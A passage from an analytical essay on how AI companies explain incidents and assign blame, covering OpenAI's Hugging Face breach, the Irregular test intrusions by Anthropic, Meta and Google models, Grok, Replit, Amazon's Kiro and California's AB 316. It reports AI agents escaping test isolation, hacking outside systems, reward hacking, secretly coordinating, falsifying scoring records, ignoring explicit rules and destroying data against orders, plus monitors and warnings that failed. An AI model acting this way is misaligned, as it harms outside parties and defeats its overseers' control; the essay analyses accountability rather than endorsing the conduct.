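| Protected speech or Section 230 | Garcia, Raine | Speech argument not accepted at an early stage in Garcia; Raine undecided |
| Misuse or unreasonable reliance by the user | Raine, Walters | Undecided in Raine; helped OpenAI win in Walters |
| No causation | Raine, Hunt | Undecided in Raine; OpenAI won Hunt on standing |
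| No duty to warn | Tumbler Ridge, Florida State | Undecided |
| The software served a customer or user who had the authority | Mobley, Amazon v. Perplexity | Not accepted at an early stage |
| The court should leave AI policy to politicians | Hunt | Not decided |

These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so the count cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole industry. Most of them concern conversations, in which a company can blame the user and does not need to blame the model. The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach are a better test of the autonomy defence, but OpenAI's public statements about them do not reveal what it will plead. A company can also argue that it could not have foreseen what its system did, which makes much the same point without the word "autonomous". Section 1714.46 does not bar that argument.

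Companies have practical reasons not to claim outright that the AI did it. A company that makes this claim concedes that its system caused the harm, which it could dispute in a causation defence. It also identifies no one else who can pay, whereas it could blame the user by arguing misuse. A company that expects to sell more agents may not want a judge to record that it cannot control them.

Of these cases, only Moffatt and Walters were decided on the merits, the first by a small-claims tribunal in Canada and the second by a trial court in Georgia, and neither decision binds other courts. Character Technologies may have settled because it feared losing or because it wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and we can't tell which from the settlement. Judges Lin and Chesney could still change their conclusions in Mobley and Amazon v. Perplexity once they have seen all the evidence.

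## The Hugging Face breach: a case study in how a company described its models' actions

OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026, ten weeks before LASST sued over it. It added updates on 28 and 29 July and a much longer account on 26 August. Some differences between the versions reflect a choice of words, but others reflect new facts, because the company was still investigating for most of that time.

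Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another, but the agents used leaked login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get online and then into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for material that would help them pass the test. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

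The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent, but did not know whose it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own tests until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treated this delay as one of the main findings of OpenAI's August report.

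### How OpenAI's description changed

| Date | Subject of the key sentences | Cause named | Company decisions admitted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | "The models" | Models "hyperfocused" on a narrow test goal | Running the test without the usual safeguards | Tighter controls; help for Hugging Face |
| 28 July | "The models"; "we" for the response | An unknown flaw in another company's software | None new | Locking away the research model; reporting the flaw |
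| 29 July | "We" | None | None | Outside review of the models' behaviour |
| 26 August | "Models" and "agents" for the breach; "we" for safeguards and response | Misalignment, missing safeguards and a weak response to warnings | Missing safeguards and monitoring; early warnings not acted on | More isolation, monitoring and alignment training; clearer authority to stop a test |

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) made its models the subject of nearly every sentence about the intrusion. It said the models found the flaws, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". This agent framing accurately identifies what issued the commands, since no employee directed the attack.

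In the same statement, OpenAI disclosed that it had run the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its commercial service. It left them off because the test would otherwise have measured the filters as well as the models' skill. OpenAI named itself as the subject when it explained this practice, but later wrote that its deployment safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", which acknowledges that the decision was deliberate but omits who made it.

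After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Here OpenAI took more credit than its later chronology supports. Its monitoring did raise an alarm on 19 July, but over activity in OpenAI's own network. Staff linked that activity to Hugging Face only after contacting that company.

OpenAI's update of 28 July mainly narrowed its account of the breach. It stressed that the test environment had given the models no direct internet access. It also changed its description of the unreleased model from "an even more capable pre-release model" to an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. The new description may well be accurate, but it also reassured customers that the model behind most of the attack was not about to become a product. The next day, OpenAI announced that METR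 and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, would assess "model behavior". Neither that phrase nor the assessment covered management decisions.

OpenAI was much more critical of itself in August. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied a longer technical report, the company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". It identified four patterns of misalignment:

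- reward hacking, which means earning a high score by an unintended route
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication between agents
- agents' adoption of one another's goals

Some of this behaviour was close to what OpenAI had wanted. According to the technical report, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, which became more common as training went on. Calling the behaviour "misalignment" places the fault in the model, but OpenAI chose the training goals and designed the rewards. The choice of test also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

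OpenAI also described protections it had left out of these tests. It already used software elsewhere to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimated that the version of this software in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding its commercial models could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. Both estimates make the omission look worse, but the second also gives customers reason to think the commercial product is much safer than the model tested.

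OpenAI's most damaging admissions concern early warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board. OpenAI disclosed in the technical report that on-call staff then advised that the test did not have to stop. The report also confirms LASST's point that OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking the compromised system offline. The blog post's timeline omits the 27 June decision, going from 26 June to a system crash on 4 July.

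OpenAI also wrote in its August blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote that they "could have". "Should" comes closer to admitting a lack of reasonable care, though different writers may simply have chosen different words.

OpenAI's remedies address both the models and the company. It is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Staff must now pause the activity that triggered any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

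### Agent framing alongside an admission of fault

OpenAI's August summary of the breach contains both descriptions in a single sentence. The company called the breach a "warning shot", evidence that "without proper safeguards" AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents took the actions, and OpenAI lacked proper safeguards. These claims are compatible because a company can fail to prevent actions that it did not direct.

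Under Rubel and colleagues' test, a company launders its agency only if it also fails to give an adequate account of its own part. OpenAI's July statement comes closer to that failure than its August one, because in July the company disclosed the missing safeguards but not the warnings. Its spokespeople may not have known about the warnings yet, although some employees did.

The August account both helped and hurt OpenAI's legal position. In the technical report, OpenAI called the breach an "outlier scenario" arising from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which would support an argument that nobody could have foreseen it. But OpenAI also described reward hacking as a long-standing problem that it had studied extensively, and it gave claimants such as LASST a dated list of warnings. Volunteering damaging facts is some evidence of sincerity, though weaker here because reporters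 had already published similar ones. The computer scientist Cal Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that people had warned OpenAI its methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

Agent framing also worked against OpenAI under its own safety policy. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that the policy rates a model's hacking ability as "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". OpenAI had promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Stressing that nobody had directed the attack strengthened the case that its models had crossed this threshold. The wording alone is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI chose agent framing for its own benefit.

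### What the independent assessment adds

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the six days they spent at OpenAI for METR and Redwood. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

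The evidence shows that the agents departed from their instructions. OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but hundreds joined it anyway. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and their attempts to falsify records were almost always aimed at the test's automatic scoring software.

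Wijk and colleagues also corrected the motive OpenAI had given in July, which was that the models were trying to get the test solutions. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret code for any task. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the code, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. According to OpenAI, its version of the software never made the check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

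News reports usually put the number of agents at about 700 or 1,200, depending on which agents they count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* therefore incorrectly reported that 1,200 agents had hacked the company. A third figure, 533, is the number of agents active on the board while the attack was growing on 11 July. More than 90 per cent of them joined the attack.

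The assessment is far less informative about OpenAI's conduct. The investigators' agreement with the company limited them to seven questions, nearly all about the models and their behaviour. OpenAI asked them to add one about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. As Greenblatt noted in a summary the next day, the agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the quality of its own investigation. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training. The public therefore still depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows about the company's decisions, and the investigators did not check OpenAI's report.

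OpenAI also had some influence over the text. It could remove non-public information, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also revised the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after the company commented on it. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents.

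### The dispute over "rogue"

OpenAI did not use the word "rogue" in its July statement, its updates or its August account. Journalists introduced the word, and some attributed it to the company. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", which does not call the models rogue. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* has a similar headline. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, did not use the word. Objections to "rogue" are therefore partly objections to reporters' wording, although OpenAI's sentences about what "the models" did made the word an easy choice.

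Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that describing the attack as an AI acting on its own spares OpenAI some of the blame. He pointed out that people had decided to turn off the safeguards and that the AI had followed the instructions in its prompt. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, similarly argued in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the system cheated to do what OpenAI asked, and that the company was "probably slightly reckless" to let it get so far.

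The evidence published in August supports what both men said about the company's part in the breach, but not their claim that the AI was doing as it was told. The agents broke an explicit rule of the test. OpenAI also reported that some agents found the message board and refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", so the prompt alone did not determine what each agent did.

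Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying malicious goals. He still held the company responsible for containing what it builds. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that the attack was the most autonomous use of a language model for hacking yet seen. But he also compared OpenAI's test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the door and leaving for the weekend.

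Newport rejects the word altogether. He argues that a language model only produces text, which a separate control program turns into actions. Language models often produce strange plans, and the ExploitGym paper had already reported that agents frequently ignored the suggested flaw and used another. Newport thinks the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness" as it tried to catch up with Anthropic. He cites the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's staff were "unsurprised" by the breach, which, if accurate, would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Newport also concluded that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened, but he wrote this before the August reports revealed how hundreds of agents from separate tests had worked together.

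Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, thinks that playing down the models' initiative hides a real danger. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Some users of the social network Bluesky had said that software has no intentions, and Newton replied in Platformer that a company under attack is unlikely to care whether the attacker is sentient. He accepted that attributing intent to models can excuse the people who built them. He thinks AI companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them.

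Other Bluesky users had called the breach a marketing stunt. Newton found this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and they had attacked one of its partners. He conceded the company might gain from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted the gain would outweigh the harm of admitting it could not control them. OpenAI did use its July statement for some promotion, encouraging security teams to apply for access to its advanced hacking models.

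Newton and Newport both blame OpenAI for poor supervision, and they differ mainly over whether better supervision would be enough. OpenAI estimated that its ordinary commercial safeguards could have made such attacks a hundred times rarer, which supports Newport's view. But the agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and Newton's view is stronger here because even a careful company can't repair a flaw before someone finds it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, shares Newton's alarm. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, she called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

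### The "agent civilizations" essay

The argument over language intensified after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the August reports in his essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described three secret AI civilizations, each rising from the remains of the one before. He compared one coordinating agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great, and called agents that gave up their test scores "brave comrades". OpenAI did not write the essay, so the essay's language is not evidence of how the company wanted people to see the breach.

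Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that Patel's story distracts readers from the human failures at OpenAI. She also notes that neither August report mentions "civilizations". The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* describes a "linguistic battlefield" where word choice can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built.

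Patel's chronology gives this criticism some support. He wrote that people at OpenAI were "more or less in the dark" about the scope of the conspiracy. His account of May and June omits the team that saw the message board in late May and the advice on 27 June to let the test continue. But Patel also criticised the company, despite his dramatic language about the agents. He called AI training "kinda sloppy", suggested that OpenAI had been lazy about its scoring software, and complained that nobody independent had investigated how agents later took over part of OpenAI's own network.

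Another critic, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, told Axios that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". This comparison makes the agents sound more predictable than they were, since some joined the attack and others refused. The economist Christian Catalini said Patel's account hides the real cause, which was the training. OpenAI's finding that it had rewarded cheating during training supports his claim. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya feared that people would use the essay to argue for shutting down open-source AI, a concern about its effects rather than its accuracy.

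Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention", "motivation" and "collaboration" when the behaviour makes no sense without them. Whatever vocabulary people use, he thinks the important question is whether more capable models with similar incentives could manipulate the training of their successors. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped with research for the essay, told Axios that it is extremely hard to discuss the breach without humanlike language. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the image of a civilization was so persuasive because the models wrote to each other in English, which made their message board look like a group of people talking.

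Investigators need some of this humanlike language, such as "assigned", "refused" and "concealed", to record what the agents did, and others can check those claims against the transcripts. Calling an agent "brave" adds a claim about its inner life that the transcripts cannot confirm. Olson argues that OpenAI's own explanation, based on reward hacking, persistence and unauthorised communication, accounts for the behaviour without loyalty or fear of death.

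## Other statements after incidents: model, mistake, employee or user

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outsiders' computers during tests in 2026. The Anthropic, Meta and Google intrusions happened in exercises built by one contractor, a security-testing firm called Irregular. Because these three companies had to explain much the same accident, the differences in their wording are easier to interpret than most. xAI, Replit and Amazon have had to explain failures in software that people were already using. All these statements can be compared by the cause the company named, the failings of its own it admitted, and what it fixed.

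### Three accounts of one contractor's tests

In Irregular's exercises, an AI agent had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that the fictional company's name matched a real internet domain because of human error, and that some test environments were online by accident. Agents looking for the fictional target could therefore find a real business. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, observes that the incidents are about what models can do if described as four laboratories losing control of four models, but about managing suppliers if described as one misconfigured test. OpenAI, the fourth laboratory, had incidents with Irregular as well as the Hugging Face breach.

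Meta blamed a supplier after its Muse Spark model hacked another company. It confirmed the hack on 5 August, and a spokesperson told CNN that the cause was "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta also told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague". Meta admitted no failing of its own in the statement, although it had chosen Irregular to test the model.

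This description could help Meta in court as well as in the press. Under American law, a company is often not liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor it hires, with exceptions for especially dangerous work. The description may also be largely accurate, since Irregular has acknowledged errors. But Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which would put some of the fault on the laboratories. In an August letter about the incident, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards.

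Google first commented publicly on the May intrusions on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* approached it about them. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that Gemini had guessed its way into three websites it thought were part of the test, and had stopped each time when it realised the site belonged to a real company. In one run, Gemini tried passwords until one worked. In the other two, it used login details it had found in public repositories.

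Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports Google's view that this was a case of "mistaken identity" in which the model "acted appropriately". According to the same article, Google said it did not tell the public about the intrusions because it did not regard them as misalignment. Google made sure that the three companies knew, and Irregular changed its procedures. Adkins also said, in the statement carried by The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), that the events showed the importance of training models to act responsibly. She may have meant that Gemini's training had worked.

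### How Anthropic changed its account

Anthropic first gave an explanation close to Google's. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) described the intrusions as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In the prompt, Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, so Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the simulation. The company called that belief "arguably" reasonable.

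Even in this first version, Anthropic admitted more than Meta or Google did in their statements. It wrote that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection and monitored the runs better, and that it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also disclosed that one model, Claude Opus 4.7, had carried on after recognising that its target was real.

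A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which withdrew the July judgement. It still gives a configuration error as the immediate cause and says the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But it adds that the error exposed two kinds of misaligned behaviour. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they recklessly pursued the task even where that could do harm.

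The evidence for this change came mostly from the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the record and editing what it saw. When the environment looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

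Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a decision by its own staff. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the first partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. A claimant trying to prove negligence could cite this passage as evidence that the company had a precaution available, a small warning sign and a commercial reason not to take the precaution.

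Anthropic may have gained from the harsher account. It presents itself as a company that takes safety unusually seriously, and the assessment supports its call for the industry to slow down together. The assessment also reassures customers. In a re-creation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, and Anthropic expects that its commercial safeguards would have blocked the main incidents. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mockingly paraphrased the July post as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

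The mockery fits the July post better than the September one. In July, Anthropic listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, mostly to its own advantage. In September, it withdrew a convenient explanation that few outsiders could have disproved and admitted a training mistake, which is some evidence of sincerity. But by then it had agreed to give METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the OpenAI breach, wide access to its records and staff, so it had a reason to correct its story before outsiders read the same transcripts. Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, while collecting transcripts for METR.

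Anthropic's retraction is also relevant to Google's statement, which defends Gemini by citing what it "thought" and the fact that it stopped. Anthropic concluded that it should not have based strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own words. It also found that a model it had praised in July for stopping may have done so by luck, because the model continued the attack in most reruns from the same record. Gemini may be different, since it stopped in all three incidents, whereas Opus 4.7 never stopped on learning that its target was real. But Google's public account was a short statement to reporters that included no comparable experiments.

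### xAI: an employee, a code update and the users

xAI's explanations of its chatbot Grok's behaviour on the social network X have named people or code, seldom the model. In February 2025, users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

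In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and that this broke company policy. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

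Two months later Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. On 12 July xAI apologised and instead blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot. For 16 hours, the update had given Grok old instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI removed the code and stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". This distinction was commercially valuable because xAI had launched a new model, Grok 4, three days earlier. It was also plausible, because new instructions can alter a chatbot's behaviour within minutes without any change to the model. But xAI both wrote the instructions and built the model, and a victim of the output would have little reason to care which was at fault.

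The company came much closer to describing Grok as a tool in January 2026, when people were using it to make sexualised images of women and children from ordinary photographs. X announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk said that Grok made images only when users asked, and that if someone tricked it into producing something unexpected, the company would fix the bug. X first restricted image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, then in mid-January blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user was a subscriber. The users who made these requests deserve blame, but the later block suggests that the company could have prevented many of the images.

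### Apologies and confessions written by models

During the same scandal, many news reports said that Grok had apologised. A user had asked it to write a heartfelt apology for an image of two young girls, and it produced one in the first person. Another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, and Grok produced that too. Some outlets also quoted another generated reply, which acknowledged lapses in Grok's safeguards and promised urgent fixes. When reporters asked xAI for comment, they received an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

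An apology of this kind can benefit a company even if the company did not arrange it. The public reads an expression of regret, but no employee has made an admission that a lawyer could use against the company. There is no sign that xAI planned this, since users wrote the requests and journalists chose the headlines.

Something similar happened at Replit, which sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The agent then deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked, which much of the coverage repeated. It also wrote that he could not restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked. Because the agent was wrong about the data, its claim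 to have panicked is weak evidence about its internal state.

Claude's written reasoning is better evidence than either of these, because the model wrote it while acting and not in reply to a leading question. But Anthropic later regretted taking that reasoning at face value.

### Replit and Amazon: the same weakness, opposite descriptions

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly to Lemkin within days. He wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". His statement described the deletion as the agent's action while accepting a fault in the product. Replit began separating customers' live databases from the copies used for development, improved its system for restoring data, and worked on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund.

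Amazon took the opposite approach to a comparable failure. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

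In its published reply, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It had told the Financial Times that an engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It also said that the interruption was brief, that it affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

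The "user" in this statement was Amazon's own engineer. Blaming the engineer could protect Kiro's reputation, as in Elish's moral crumple zone, but could not shift responsibility outside the company. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to its cloud customers, which made a story about an AI-caused outage particularly unwelcome. Employees told the Financial Times that the agents had the same permissions as their operators and that nobody had required the usual second approval. If so, the engineer was working within arrangements that Amazon's managers had allowed.

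In its published reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It argues that any tool, or a person typing commands, could have done the same damage with the same permissions. Gizmodo accepts this but answers that a person did not do it. The outage appears to have required both the permissions and Kiro's choice, and Amazon named only the permissions as the cause.

Replit and Amazon had both let an agent change a live system without an adequate barrier, and both responded by adding one. Replit blamed itself for the missing barrier, while Amazon blamed a user. The facts partly explain the difference. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and Replit had not given him the separation that would have protected his data, while Amazon says its engineer had a default safeguard and unusually wide permissions. Replit was also responding to an angry customer with a large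 online following, whereas Amazon was responding to a newspaper.

### The statements compared

| Statement | Cause named | Own failing admitted | Main repairs | System and injured party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent; a deletion that should have been impossible | Yes, in the product | Separate databases, easier restoration | On sale; a customer |
| xAI, May 2025 | An unauthorised change to the prompt | Review process bypassed | Published prompts, review, monitoring | In public use; readers |
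| xAI, July 2025 | A code update | Faulty instructions | Removed the code | In public use; readers |
| xAI and X, January 2026 | Users, with occasional bugs | None | Paid access, then a block on some edits | In public use; people in the images |
| Amazon, February 2026 | An engineer's access settings | Permissions too broad | Peer review, training | On sale, used internally; no reported complaints |
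| Anthropic, July 2026 | Misconfigured test, Claude's false belief | Weak checks and monitoring | Closer monitoring of tests and vendors | Under test; three outside organisations |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Misconfigured test and misalignment | Training decision, inadequate testing | New tests, more alignment training, outside review | Under test; the same, plus those in a fourth incident |
| Meta, August 2026 | The contractor's misconfiguration | None | Investigation promised | Under test; one outside company |
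| Google, September 2026 | Mistaken identity during a test | None | Contractor changed its procedures | Under test; three outside companies |

Companies' explanations seem to depend most on whether the system was on sale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote freely about what their models believed and decided during tests. Four of the five statements about systems already in use put the main cause outside the model, in a prompt, a code path, a permission or a user. This makes commercial sense, because customers can more easily accept that a faulty setting has been fixed than that the model they use every day made a bad choice. There is also the innocent explanation that safety tests exist to find out how a model behaves, so the staff who write about them naturally discuss its behaviour.

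The companies' statements also depended on who had been harmed. Replit, the only company here facing a named customer who had lost data, made the plainest admission and offered a refund. xAI's customers were often the people doing the harm, and the victims had no contract with the company, so blaming users hurt xAI less than it would have hurt Replit.

What a company sells is a weaker guide to how it explains an incident. Anthropic sells safety and found misalignment. Amazon and Replit both sell autonomous agents, but Amazon denied what it called an "AI autonomy issue", while Replit blamed its agent. Google and OpenAI sell agents and also advertise their safety work, so almost any explanation they gave would fit what they sell.

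Timing could explain some of the contrast. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted much more after a month or two of investigation than they had at first, and Meta's statement came early. Timing is a weaker excuse for Google, since Irregular says it notified all the affected laboratories in late July.

Nine statements from six companies cannot establish a pattern across the industry, particularly when each incident became known because it was embarrassing. A failure that a company quietly repaired and described candidly to one customer would not appear in the table. The companies also hold most of the evidence. Amazon and the *Financial Times* still disagree about the earlier outage. Amazon called the claim about AWS "entirely false" in its post, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

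Amazon may well be right that the permissions were wrong, and Meta may be right about Irregular. According to the Financial Times, Amazon wrote an internal postmortem of the December outage. It would probably show whether Amazon's engineers blamed the permissions before any reporter contacted the company.

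## Lobbying and legislation: what companies asked for and what lawmakers enacted

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) became section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which bars the autonomy defence. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, covers deployers as well as developers, and applies to every kind of civil claim.

Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. If the furniture shop sued in California over its deleted records, neither the developer nor the bookkeeping firm could escape liability by arguing that the assistant made the choice. Either could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the deletion, or that the employee was partly at fault for giving a vague instruction.

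### The arguments over AB 316

The bill's author, Democratic assemblywoman Maggy Krell, pointed to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*). Legislative staff made a more general argument in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025). They quoted the Air Canada ruling and said the bill would codify something obvious, that developers and deployers are responsible for harm their technology does. They called AI systems "tools used by human beings", meaning that some person or company must answer for the harm, not that users should bear the blame. They thought a court should work out who was responsible. A footnote quotes ChatGPT agreeing that a defendant could not avoid liability by saying its AI had acted autonomously.

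The staff expected the rule to matter more as AI systems become less predictable. They described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning. They thought an AI would eventually do something its owner did not want and nobody could trace to a design choice. An employer can sometimes avoid vicarious liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job, and the staff wondered whether owners of a rogue AI would try the same argument.

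The bill's supporters included unions, children's groups, consumer groups and Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members could gain from more lawsuits. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, argued that families could not wait for judges to settle the question, since courts had taken 25 years to apply product-liability law to Amazon's marketplace.

Three business groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that it put the "cart before the horse" by listing what defendants could not argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. TechNet, which represents technology executives, warned that the bill could impose strict liability and that it removed arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) quotes a joint letter in which TechNet and the California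 Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of stopping defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but feared that courts would exclude evidence about "causation, foreseeability of harm, and the comparative fault of other parties".

On 2 September 2025 the Senate added a list of the defences that remain available, and its wording closely follows that phrase. *AB 316* (2025), by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, still lists both groups as opponents, but staff compiled the list of opponents on the day of the amendment and may not have heard from the groups since. The bill then passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 78 to 0.

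The trade groups' letters are poor evidence that the industry wanted to keep the autonomy defence, because the groups fought hardest for foreseeability and user error, which are much more likely to work in court. It is also hard to tell what any one developer wanted, because the list of positions in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) names no individual AI developer.

### Did AB 316 change the law?

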